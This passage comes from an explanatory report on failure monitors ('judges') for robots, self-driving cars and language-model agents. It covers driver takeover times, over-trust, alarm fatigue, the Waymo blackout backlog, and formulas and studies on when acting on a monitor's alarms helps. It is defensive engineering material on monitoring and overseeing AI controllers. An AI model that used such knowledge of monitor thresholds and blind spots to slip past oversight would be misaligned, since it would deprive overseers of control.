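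In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of only 1.14 seconds from the data of another analysis, which covered 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. They think the difference suggests that results from driving simulators may not apply to real cars. The manufacturers' test drivers are probably also more alert than ordinary drivers.

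The table shows results from three of the experiments in the review. Conditions differed between experiments, so only rows within the same pair are comparable.

| Drivers and what they were doing | Form of the request | Average takeover time (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Young, no other task, light traffic | Sound | 2.58 s (0.97) |
| Young, no other task, heavy traffic | Sound | 3.52 s (1.17) |
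| Young, reading | Visual and sound | 3.61 s (1.79) |
| Old, reading | Visual and sound | 4.33 s (1.84) |
| All ages, watching a video | Visual only | 2.42 s (1.09) |
| All ages, watching a video | Visual, sound and vibration | 1.95 s (1.07) |

A warning timed for the average driver will come too late for many others. An older reader who is one standard deviation slower than average needs about 6.2 seconds to respond, and the distributions have a long tail of slow responses.

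The first input is also only the start of the response. In one experiment at 120 kilometres per hour, drivers had 7 seconds before the car reached a hazard and took 2.89 seconds on average to respond. By then the car had travelled about 96 metres, and the driver still had to brake or change lanes. Liang and colleagues compared recommended warning times with measured takeover times across ten studies. On average, the studies recommended 8.65 seconds of warning and drivers took 2.65 seconds to respond, which left 6.00 seconds.

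Some judges give much less warning than this. The catheter robot's judge typically gave about 3 seconds in simulation, and MIND gave about 2. A surgeon already watching the X-ray may well respond faster than a driver who is reading, but would have little time to correct anything.

When drivers get a longer warning, they use some of the extra time to respond more slowly. In an experiment with warnings of 3 to 15 seconds, the average takeover time was 2.07 seconds with the shortest warning and 3.47 seconds with an 11-second one. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore expect results to improve as the warning gets longer and then to decline gradually. They suggest that the car should predict how long each driver needs and add a margin, but nobody has yet measured how results vary with warning length, which would determine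 the right margin.

A person who takes over may still control the machine badly. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models drivers in the first few seconds after a handover, when they are still forming a picture of the traffic. The model has adjustable settings for delay in acting, sensitivity to approaching objects and errors in judging distance, and it updates them from the driver's steering and pedal movements. In tests with 41 people, it predicted more of the hazardous takeovers, and predicted them earlier, than versions without the updates. The car could use such a forecast to correct an unsafe input, which would give it a judge for the driver as well as for the AI.

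### Over-trust and missing warnings

A driver can look at a hazard and still do nothing if the automation has worked well until then. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this for Volvo in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. The drivers had to supervise highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

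To prevent such crashes, the researchers had used reminders that kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and had explicitly told some drivers about the system's limits. The drivers who crashed had seen the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it. Sun and colleagues likewise describe eyes on the road and hands on the wheel as weak indicators of a safe takeover, although carmakers routinely check for both.

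When a validity judge misses a failure, the person is in the same position as Volvo's drivers, with no warning and a machine that has been reliable so far. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this a silent failure. It cites earlier experiments in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than when they were driving manually, and drifted out of their lane more often if they were busy with another task.

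Wang and colleagues studied whether a display could help drivers when the car gives no alarm. In their study, 48 drivers used a simulator of a car that needs constant supervision. One group saw only the road. The other groups also saw an overlay on the windscreen view, which showed coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line along its planned path, or both. Each driver faced six failures without an alarm, such as one in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board. In the overlay, the hazard had no box around it or the green line ran through it, so an attentive driver could notice the mismatch with the road.

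Drivers failed to intervene in 32 of the 218 failures analysed, about 15%. The average intervention came only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. The margin was about 0.6 seconds shorter at night, and about a second shorter for hazards that were hidden at first.

The type of display had no clear direct effect on whether drivers took over. Compared with no display, the boxes raised drivers' ratings of how well they understood the situation by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Drivers who rated their understanding higher took over more often, so Wang and colleagues conclude that a display can help indirectly, by improving awareness. With only 12 drivers for each display, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

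The effect on trust is more worrying. The green line raised trust in the car by 15.5 points, and the line and boxes together raised it by 20.8. The average trust score across all drivers was 45.7. The combined display raised trust even though the car failed in every test, and it did not measurably improve awareness over no display. Real drivers might do worse than the participants, who had practised with a silent failure beforehand and met another every few minutes.

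### False alarms and loss of practice

People who hear many false alarms respond to fewer alarms, including real ones, which researchers call alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), people worked on one task while alarms sounded for another. About 90% of the participants answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were real, so if half were real, they answered about half.

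When failures are rare, this can lead a supervisor to miss most of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 robot runs, the judge caught 19 of 20 failures, but only 28% of its alarms were real. A supervisor who answered 28% of the alarms, and could not tell which were real, would respond to about five of those 19 failures. The judge would detect 95% of all failures, but the supervisor would respond to only about 27%. Someone guarding a real machine would probably answer more often, because more is at stake than in a laboratory task, and might also be able to check an alarm before dismissing it.

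But reducing the number of alarms leaves the person with little practice at responding to one. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, even if they said they rarely practised. But many had trouble with the mental tasks of flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. A person who receives a warning has to do this kind of thinking before moving the controls.

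People's skills may fade quickly when they work with an AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied doctors in Poland whose hospitals had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during an examination. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the drop.

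### Rationing requests for help

One person can supervise several machines if each requests help only occasionally, and a judge can control how often this happens. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a method that lets a robot request a human takeover when its situation is unlike its training data, or when a second network estimates that the robot is unlikely to finish its task. An engineer chooses how much of the time the person should be in control, and the method uses past scores to set thresholds that only about that share of situations will exceed.

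In a test of ThriftyDAgger, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate task that demanded concentration. With ThriftyDAgger, the people did 58% better at their own task than with the next best method, and the robots did 80% better at theirs. The test was small and simulated, and a city fleet would have many more robots, but the result suggests that a judge can save a person's attention for when it is needed.

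The thresholds control the average number of requests under conditions like those in the past. If one unusual event affects every machine, all their scores can rise together, and so can the number of requests.

The number of people needed depends on how many requests arrive and how long each one takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet of cars sends 250 requests an hour and each takes a person 30 seconds. That is 7,500 seconds of work per hour, which keeps about 2 people busy. If requests rise to 6,000 an hour, the work grows to 180,000 seconds and keeps 50 people busy.

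If only 40 people are on duty, they can answer 4,800 requests an hour at 30 seconds each, so the backlog grows by 1,200 an hour. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. The resulting traffic jams may make each request harder to answer. If the average answer then takes 45 seconds, the fleet needs 75 people to keep up.

### The San Francisco blackout

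On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in the city that day.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes it also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can safely proceed. Like a warning, the request informs a person, but the car also waits for the answer, possibly in a traffic lane. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these requests as a precaution early in its operations, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

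Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. Some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars stood still at dark intersections while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its taxi service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots. Service resumed in most of the city the next day.

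Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. But between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car counted as unable to proceed without help. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of these stops, and someone had to fetch it in the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so it does not measure how much the confirmation requests held up traffic.

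Fortune reports that some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. One resident counted five crowding the intersection outside his flat.

Accounts of the effect on emergency services differ. Waymo's filing mentions two cases in which emergency workers moved a car themselves. A company representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" of stalled cars obstructing emergency vehicles, according to *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026). Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, later testified that police had to help clear Waymos from at least four intersections, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. One of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with the company. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor,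 said stalled cars had hindered crews on their way to the substation, according to *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (SFist, 2026).

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the system was overwhelmed on the night of the blackout. Waymo said at the hearing, in March 2026, that about 70 remote workers are available at any given time for its entire fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 per worker. That may be enough on a normal day, when cars run into difficulties at different times. If all 829 cars in the blackout area had asked for help at once, each worker would have had about 12 requests to answer, even with none from other cities.

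Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, because the company could not cope with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. By Waymo's timeline, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Koopman also asked what would happen in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped cars could block the roads. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he argues that regulators should now require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

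The way requests were queued may have added to the delay. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so particular cars may have needed to be freed first, and a queue that treats every car separately cannot account for this. Smith also objects to a car pausing in an active lane while it waits, which a human driver would not do. A better fallback would keep the car moving safely or take it out of traffic until an answer came.

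Waymo has since made two changes to address the backlog. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark an area as having a blackout. Cars there then send fewer requests and, according to Waymo, cross dark intersections "more decisively". This reduces the backlog by leaving more decisions to the AI. It should help in the next power cut, but less in a kind of emergency that nobody has prepared the cars for. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and further training for emergency workers.

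After Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, San Francisco's mayor called for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

### Should a person make the decision?

People who want a human to decide often argue that the human may know more about the situation than the machine does. For example, a remote worker may know that a whole district has lost power when a car can see only one dark traffic light. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says in Cyprus Mail that remote workers exist for when the system does not respond as it should. She concludes from the blackout that companies need backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, and that the federal government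 should regulate them. Robertshaw and colleagues also want an operator to stay in charge of their catheter robot.

A person may also catch errors that the judge shares with the AI. A judge that reads the AI's internal features, or that learned from similar images, may be wrong in the same situations. Someone with years of driving experience has learned from other sources. That advantage shrinks if the person sees only the machine's camera feed. A human watching the same video could not tell whether the opaque cup was full of coffee either.

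Accountability is a further reason. SFist quotes the labour activist Steve Zeltzer, who notes that a human driver can get a citation or lose their licence, and who sees no equivalent for a driverless taxi. CBS News's report on a union protest outside the March hearing quotes Theresa Rutherford, the leader of a public-service union, as saying that non-human tools need control and "proper oversight". The protesters were also worried about their jobs, but that does not make the argument wrong.

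A person may respond too slowly to a warning. The mobile robot in the stopping-distance example needed 1.54 metres to stop automatically. If it first had to wait 2.72 seconds for a person, the average from the 520 takeovers, it would travel another 4 metres before braking. Attention is also a problem. More than a quarter of Volvo's drivers crashed even though they had their eyes on the road and a duty to intervene.

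Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that less human involvement would make driverless cars safer. He says the blackout cut the cars' mobile connection, and that they could have pulled over without it if regulations had not required one. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of confirmation requests. If Waymo is right, the lost connection was not the main problem. But Riggs's broader point still holds, because cars that didn't need confirmation would not have had to wait for it.

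The last objection is that a company can meet a demand for human control by putting someone in charge who has no realistic chance to act but who takes the blame if the whole system fails. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, for example, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. Liang and colleagues argue that a car that gives its driver too little time to take over exposes the driver to preventable harm, and that a crash may then be caused as much by the system's design as by the driver's behaviour.

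Objections about speed and attention apply mainly to decisions that a person makes in the moment. People at Waymo had time to deliberate before they suspended the company's entire Bay Area service in November 2026, after several of its cars had stalled in heavy rain the week before. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company discussed the forecast with the city for several days and stopped the service before the next storms arrived.

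## When does acting on a verdict do more good than doing nothing?

Acting on a verdict disrupts the machine's work, whether a person or the machine responds. If a taxi company suspends service for a storm that turns out to be mild, it has cancelled rides for nothing. If a robot arm stops partway through a task that was going well, it has to start again. A judge that predicts failures accurately can therefore still make a machine perform worse. Its alarms may come too late for any response to help, the response may not fix the problem, or false alarms may ruin more runs than true alarms save.

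Suppose that 100 of a robot's 1,000 runs would fail if nobody intervened. A response to the judge's alarms rescues 30% of those runs but spoils 10% of the runs that would have succeeded. It saves 30 runs and ruins 90, so the robot would have done better without it. In general, if a fraction p of runs would fail, and the response rescues a fraction r of these and spoils a fraction h of the others, the success rate changes by

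p × r − (1 − p) × h.

This is positive only if p is greater than h/(r + h), which is 25% in the example.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) proposed this rule after experiments with software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. Although the judge had an AUROC of 0.94, acting on its verdicts cut one agent's success rate at answering questions by 26 percentage points. Another agent failed about 94% of the time on simulated household tasks, and acting on the same judge's verdicts raised its success rate by 2.8 points. The paper recommends estimating p, r and h in a trial of about 50 tasks, with and without the response, before putting the response into use.

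### Which failures could the robot still avoid?

Researchers cannot easily measure r and h on a physical robot, because each run can continue in only one way. For the same reason, nobody could tell whether the catheter robot's automatic withdrawals had helped. In a simulator, researchers can return to the same moment and try a different action.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, did this on a large scale. The researchers used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA. The main tests used LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to LIBERO benchmark tasks. The researchers recorded 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the simulator and the controller every 8 or 10 steps. They then restarted runs from these states with small random changes to the arm's movements,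 producing 128,340 alternative continuations.

From each saved state, they tried two responses: letting the controller continue, or running a fixed recovery script in which the arm freezes, puts down whatever it seems to be holding, backs away and returns control to the AI. They called a state recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the robot had at least a 50% chance of finishing the task in the time left. The table shows how many failed runs contained at least one recoverable state.

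| Controller and conditions | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ordinary tasks, noisy movements | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ordinary tasks, noisier movements | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, one response or the other could recover 34 of the 66 failures. Neither could recover the remaining 32 at any saved moment, so even a perfect judge could not have saved most of them with these responses. The script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures in this row, made no difference for π0.5, and did worse than continuing when the researchers had weakened OpenVLA-OFT with noise. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on the available response as well as the state.

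The chance to recover also disappeared early. With continuation alone, the last recoverable state in the 14 OpenVLA-OFT runs typically came at step 44 of 220. In the runs where the robot later dropped an object, that state typically came 34 steps before the drop, so anyone who waited to see the object fall would have been too late.

When the response was continuation, every judge in the study was too late as well, raising its alarm after the last recoverable state in more than half of the failures where the researchers could compare the two times. For OpenVLA-OFT, the opportunity to recover was so short that an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, so late alarms alone do not show that the judges were bad at timing.

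### How many false alarms are affordable?

An alarm that comes too late to rescue a run can still save time. If a robot would otherwise keep failing until its time limit, it is better to stop it, put the objects back and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues call this stop-and-reset and calculated how many false alarms would make it worse than never intervening.

They measure all costs in resets. One reset costs 1, and time costs c per step. The other quantities are:

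- p, the fraction of runs that fail
- d, the fraction of failing runs in which the judge raises an alarm
- f, the fraction of successful runs in which it raises a false alarm
- T_f and t_f, the length of a failing run and the time of the alarm in it
- T_s and t_s, the length a successful run would have had and the time of the false alarm in it
- C, the expected cost of completing a task from a fresh start without any intervention

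A failing run ends in a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the time that was left, c(T_f − t_f). The average saving per run is

p × d × c(T_f − t_f).

A false alarm is more expensive. It adds a reset and the cost C of doing the task again, although the robot no longer spends time finishing the original run. The average loss per run is

(1 − p) × f × [1 + C − c(T_s − t_s)].

The response breaks even when the saving equals the loss. Solving for f gives the highest affordable false-alarm rate:

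f* = [p/(1 − p)] × d × c(T_f − t_f) / [1 + C − c(T_s − t_s)].

The researchers applied this to a simple judge that raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for a while. They had set its threshold to produce false alarms in 5% of successful runs. They assumed that a typical successful run of 97 steps counts for a tenth as much as a reset, so c is 0.1/97, or about 0.00103.

With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, 13.7% of runs failed, and the judge raised an alarm in 87.9% of these. The alarm came at step 133 on average, 87 steps before the time limit, so each detected failure saved about 0.090 resets. The expected cost C was 0.297. Successful runs with a false alarm would have lasted another 54 steps on average, worth 0.056 resets, so a false alarm cost 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.241 resets. The break-even rate is then

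f* = (0.137/0.863) × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.241 ≈ 1.01%.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failing runs with an alarm | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average alarm time in failing runs (of 220 steps) | 133 | 129 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Observed false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

The observed rates were 7 and 16 times the break-even rates, above which acting on the alarms does more harm than good. Acting on this judge's alarms added 0.0835 resets per completed OpenVLA-OFT task, an increase of about 28%.

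A better judge could have raised only slightly more false alarms before doing more harm than good. Even one that recognised every failure at the first step would have reached that limit with false alarms in about 3% of OpenVLA-OFT's successful runs and slightly over 2% of π0.5's. For OpenVLA-OFT, the limit is so low because each false alarm would still lose about five times as much as such a judge gained on each failure, and successful runs were about six times as common as failures.

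The result does not depend much on how heavily time is weighted against resets. When the researchers varied the weight of a typical successful run from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, acting on the judge's alarms always did worse overall than never intervening.

### Accurate judges that were not worth acting on

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested judges based on jerky commands, on disagreement between several plans sampled from the controller, and on the controller's internal features, as in SAFE. They rated each judge by five common measures of accuracy and timing, and then by whether stopping and resetting the machine on its alarms gave a better result than never intervening. A judge passed if the improvement was larger than the statistical uncertainty.

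The judges passed on accuracy and timing measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms never did better than not intervening in the 15 comparisons that tested this. The 75 comparisons are not independent, since several use the same runs and similar measures. Even so, anyone choosing a judge by its accuracy would have installed one that made the robot more expensive to run.

The judges did badly for different reasons. The one that watched for a lack of movement was too slow. The SAFE-style judge separated failures from successes well, but its threshold did not carry over to new runs. The researchers aimed for false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but one version averaged 26.5%, which added about half a reset per task. The judge based on disagreement between plans raised false alarms in only 2.3% of successful runs, but was still estimated to do slightly worse than never intervening.

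A timer that stopped every unfinished run at step 168, without looking at any sensor, was among the best options. It did worse than never intervening by only 0.0038 resets per task, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Every failed run lasted until the time limit, as in the simulations used to test SAFE, and this inflated the ordinary accuracy scores. The movement judge's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when it could use only the early part of each run.

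Stop-and-reset helped in some tests where failures were common. With the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, acting on the SAFE-style judge's alarms took fewer resets per task than never intervening in three of six tests. The largest reduction, 0.043 resets per task, came where 34% of runs failed. The formula explains part of this, because its factor p/(1 − p) is 0.52 when 34% of runs fail but only 0.16 when 13.7% do.

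Acting on a verdict can do more harm than doing nothing even when failures are frequent. In the noisiest condition, 87 of 150 runs failed, and the movement judge raised false alarms in 9.7% of successful runs. That is about the highest rate at which acting would still have helped if the judge had caught every failure promptly. It missed some failures and detected others late, so acting on its verdicts added 0.26 resets per task.

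Triggering the recovery script instead of a reset made the added harm 3.1 to 13.4 times smaller, because a false alarm then interrupted a run without discarding it. Even with the script, no judge was clearly better than never intervening on the two main LIBERO-Plus tests. The researchers also tried choosing each threshold to minimise harm instead of aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. In five of eight cases, the resulting threshold was so high that the judge never raised an alarm on the test runs.

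### What changes when a failure does damage?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues got these results entirely in simulation, where every failed run ended by running out of time, so the only benefit of stopping early was saving a few seconds. They point out that failures on physical robots may cause damage, delays and recovery work that the benchmark leaves out. They also tested only one recovery script, and a better one might rescue more runs.

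The formula can include damage, but the damage figures have to be assumed because *RESCUE* did not measure damage. Suppose each failure does damage equivalent to ten resets, an alarm in a failing run averts half of it, and stopping a good run does no damage. With the other OpenVLA-OFT figures unchanged, each detected failure now saves 5 + 0.090 = 5.090 resets.

False alarms become more expensive too, because the replacement run may fail and do damage. There are 0.137/0.863 = 0.159 failures for every completed task, so the damage adds 1.59 resets to C, which rises from 0.297 to 1.887. A false alarm then costs 1 + 1.887 − 0.056 = 2.831 resets, and the break-even rate is

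f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 5.090 / 2.831 ≈ 25%.

The movement judge's observed rate of 7.25% is now well within the limit. Under these assumptions, stopping on its alarms would save money instead of wasting it, even though the judge makes the same errors as before. The expected cost of a completed task would fall from about 1.89 resets to 1.34.

If alarms still averted half the damage, acting on this judge would break even at damage of about 1.3 resets per failure, well below ten. The share averted matters more. If damage were worth ten resets but the alarms averted only a twentieth of it, the break-even rate would be 2.9%, and acting on the judge would again do more harm than good. An alarm could easily avert that little if it sounded after the robot had dropped the pan.

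### Studies in which acting helped

*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the moment of damage is clear. A robot arm moving at its maximum speed carries a loose box on a flat tray, and a sudden change of direction can make the box slide off. The researchers wanted their judge to raise an alarm while an emergency stop could still keep the box on the tray, so they first had to find out how late a stop could still work.

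They took a run in which the box fell and repeated it with an emergency stop halfway to the fall. If the box stayed on, they tried a later stop, and if it fell, an earlier one. They halved the interval each time until they found the latest step at which stopping worked. They did this in simulation and on a physical arm, where someone had to put the box back before every attempt. They then trained the judge to give a risk score of 0.5 at that step and 1 at the fall. The judge uses two cameras to compare the box's movement with the tray's, and also reads the arm's positions and speeds.

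In tests based on 254 physical runs, Shangguan and colleagues counted late alarms as false, and 94.4% of the alarms were correct and in time. The judge detected 98.5% of the failing runs that had no late alarm. On average, the alarms came 93% of the way to the last useful moment. A run lasts little more than a second, so warning a person would have been useless.

The researchers also connected the score to the arm's speed. The arm moves at full speed when the risk is 0 and slows steadily to its lowest speed as the risk rises to 0.5. In one example, the arm originally dropped the box 0.86 seconds into a run that should have taken 1.2. With the speed control it finished in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8. One example does not show how often slowing down prevents a fall, but it shows why false alarms are less of a problem with this response than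 with a reset, since slowing down briefly for no reason adds only a fraction of a second.

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) responds to an alarm by correcting the controller's plan. The controller issues commands in batches of 50 steps, or 5 seconds, and receives no new images until the batch ends. If an object slips from the gripper in the first second, the robot may continue for the next four with an empty gripper. The judge predicts what the camera images should show if the commands are working and compares this with the actual images. After an alarm, the controller uses the current view of the scene to rewrite the rest of the batch. The larger the mismatch, the further the new commands may depart from the old ones.

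On simulated kitchen tasks, the full system succeeded in 36.1% of runs, compared with 27.6% for a version that replanned about as often but at fixed intervals. The judge's choice of when to replan accounted for 3.9 points of this difference. The rest came from a better method of rewriting commands and a memory of completed steps.

In a separate test with no artificial disturbances, the success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.9%. The response prevented 21.6% of the failures that would have happened without it, but caused failures in 2.7% of the runs that would have succeeded. Under the rule from Vasudev and colleagues, a response with these rates helps if more than about 11% of runs would fail without it. In this test, about 39% did.

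Responding to an alarm helped only when the controller produced new commands quickly. Liu, Sun and colleagues disturbed the robot on purpose, for example by pushing an object, and varied how long the controller took to produce new commands. The robot succeeded in 55.8% of these runs with no delay, 47.6% with the normal delay of 0.3 seconds, and 31.4% with a delay of one second. When it ignored the alarm and waited for the next batch of commands, it succeeded in 34.0%, so responding with a one-second delay was worse than not responding.

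The researchers also examined 140 of the runs that still failed after a disturbance. In 31% of them the alarm was missing or too late, and in 24% the robot had reached an unrecoverable state before the new commands could take effect. In 14%, the controller had misinterpreted the task or had no good alternative, so a correct alarm could not help. Unnecessary interventions caused only 5% of these failures.

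A failing controller may not be the best one to fix the problem. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) uses a small controller, SmolVLA, for most of the control and switches to π0.5, which is about nine times as large, when a judge predicts failure from SmolVLA's internal activity. Chen ran 700 simulated attempts under each of several conditions, with the same starting positions every time.

SmolVLA alone failed in 646 of its 700 runs. With *AEGIS*, the robot succeeded in 65 of those 646 (10.1%), but it failed in 10 of the 54 that SmolVLA had completed alone. Overall, its success rate rose from 7.7% to 15.6%. To check whether the judge's timing mattered, Chen also switched to π0.5 at moments chosen without the judge. Switches with the same total use of π0.5 and similar timing rescued 4.6% of the failures, and switches at random moments rescued 5.1%, both about half the rate with the judge.

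The table applies the rule from Vasudev and colleagues to the two studies.

| Response | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled | Helps if failures exceed | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CheckVLA*, judge chooses when to replan | 21.6% | 2.7% | 11% | 39% |
| Replanning at fixed intervals | 12.3% | 4.6% | 27% | 39% |
| *AEGIS*, judge chooses when to switch | 10.1% | 18.5% | 65% | 92% |
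| Switching at random moments | 5.1% | 18.5% | 78% | 92% |

*AEGIS* looks useful here largely because SmolVLA failed so often. If a better small controller failed in half of its runs, and the response rescued the same proportion of failing runs and spoiled the same proportion of successful ones, *AEGIS* would lower the success rate by about 4 points. The 65% threshold is uncertain because it depends on only 54 successful runs.

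The judge may be unnecessary if the larger controller, π0.5, can run all the time. In Chen's tests, π0.5 alone succeeded in 36.0% of runs, more than twice as many as the combination. But *AEGIS* used π0.5 for only 38% of the steps, which Chen estimates cuts computation by more than half. That estimate is based on the sizes of the two models, not on measured running times.

*VLA-Corrector* (2026) also describes a recovery method that often worked in simulation. Its judge detected 94.9% of failures, but only 61.1% of the failures it flagged were real. An additional check before the system acted raised that share to 79.2%, and the recovery then succeeded about 75% of the time.

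These findings are compatible with those of *RESCUE*. The failure rates in *CheckVLA* and *AEGIS* were much higher than the 11% to 14% in *RESCUE*'s main tests. Their responses also let the run continue after a false alarm, while stop-and-reset always discards the run. *CheckVLA* and *AEGIS* counted completed tasks, whereas *RESCUE* also penalized time and resets. All three used simulations, so none measured what a wrong intervention does to a physical robot or the people near it.

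### Predicting the benefit of a response

A failure score also doesn't show which action would help. Suppose a robot has a loose grip on a block in one run and has dropped the block out of reach in another. Both runs may have an 80% risk of failure, so a threshold on the score treats them the same way. But the robot should tighten its grip in the first run and give up and start again in the second.

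Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, compared three options for software agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation: continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. They replayed each run to the same point before trying each option. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and these two kinds of state were mixed together across the whole range of scores. Making the scores more accurate as probabilities did not help separate them, because it left the states in the same order.

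The researchers then trained a judge on the outcome of handing over instead of on whether the agent would fail, keeping the inputs, type of model and method for choosing thresholds the same. The average loss compared with the best option in each state fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where completing a task is worth about 1. In a test on 300 new tasks, with a stronger language model in place of the expert, a controller trained on such outcomes handed over in 35% of tasks and the agent succeeded in 45%. With a judge trained to predict failure, the system handed over in 48% and the agent succeeded in 37%.

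The same approach could work for robots, but it requires data on what each response would have achieved from the same state. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues collected such data in their simulator but did not train a new judge on it. On a physical machine, someone has to recreate the situation for every response. Shangguan and colleagues found this laborious even with a single box on a tray, and it would be out of the question for responses to a car crash or a perforated vein.

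## What have automatic overrides done in aircraft and cars?

Fighter jets, airliners and cars have had automatic overrides for years. The records of these overrides include crashes, injuries and rescues, which most experiments on learned judges leave out.

Most of these systems follow fixed rules in which an engineer has specified the condition that triggers the override, such as a measured angle above a limit. Neural networks often identify the objects around a car, but a fixed rule then determines whether it brakes. In aircraft and ordinary cars, the override takes control from a human rather than an AI.

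Even so, some of the evidence applies to learned judges. A dive or a sudden stop has the same physical effect whether a formula or a neural network triggered it, and the people on board have the same few seconds to respond. The error rates do not apply, because fixed rules are much easier to test, and a low false-alarm rate in a rule-based system is no reason to expect one from a learned judge.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

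Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged jet into the ground because they have fainted in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or fixed their attention on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over to prevent them.

The system reads the jet's position and motion and compares them with a stored terrain map. It repeatedly calculates the path the jet would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

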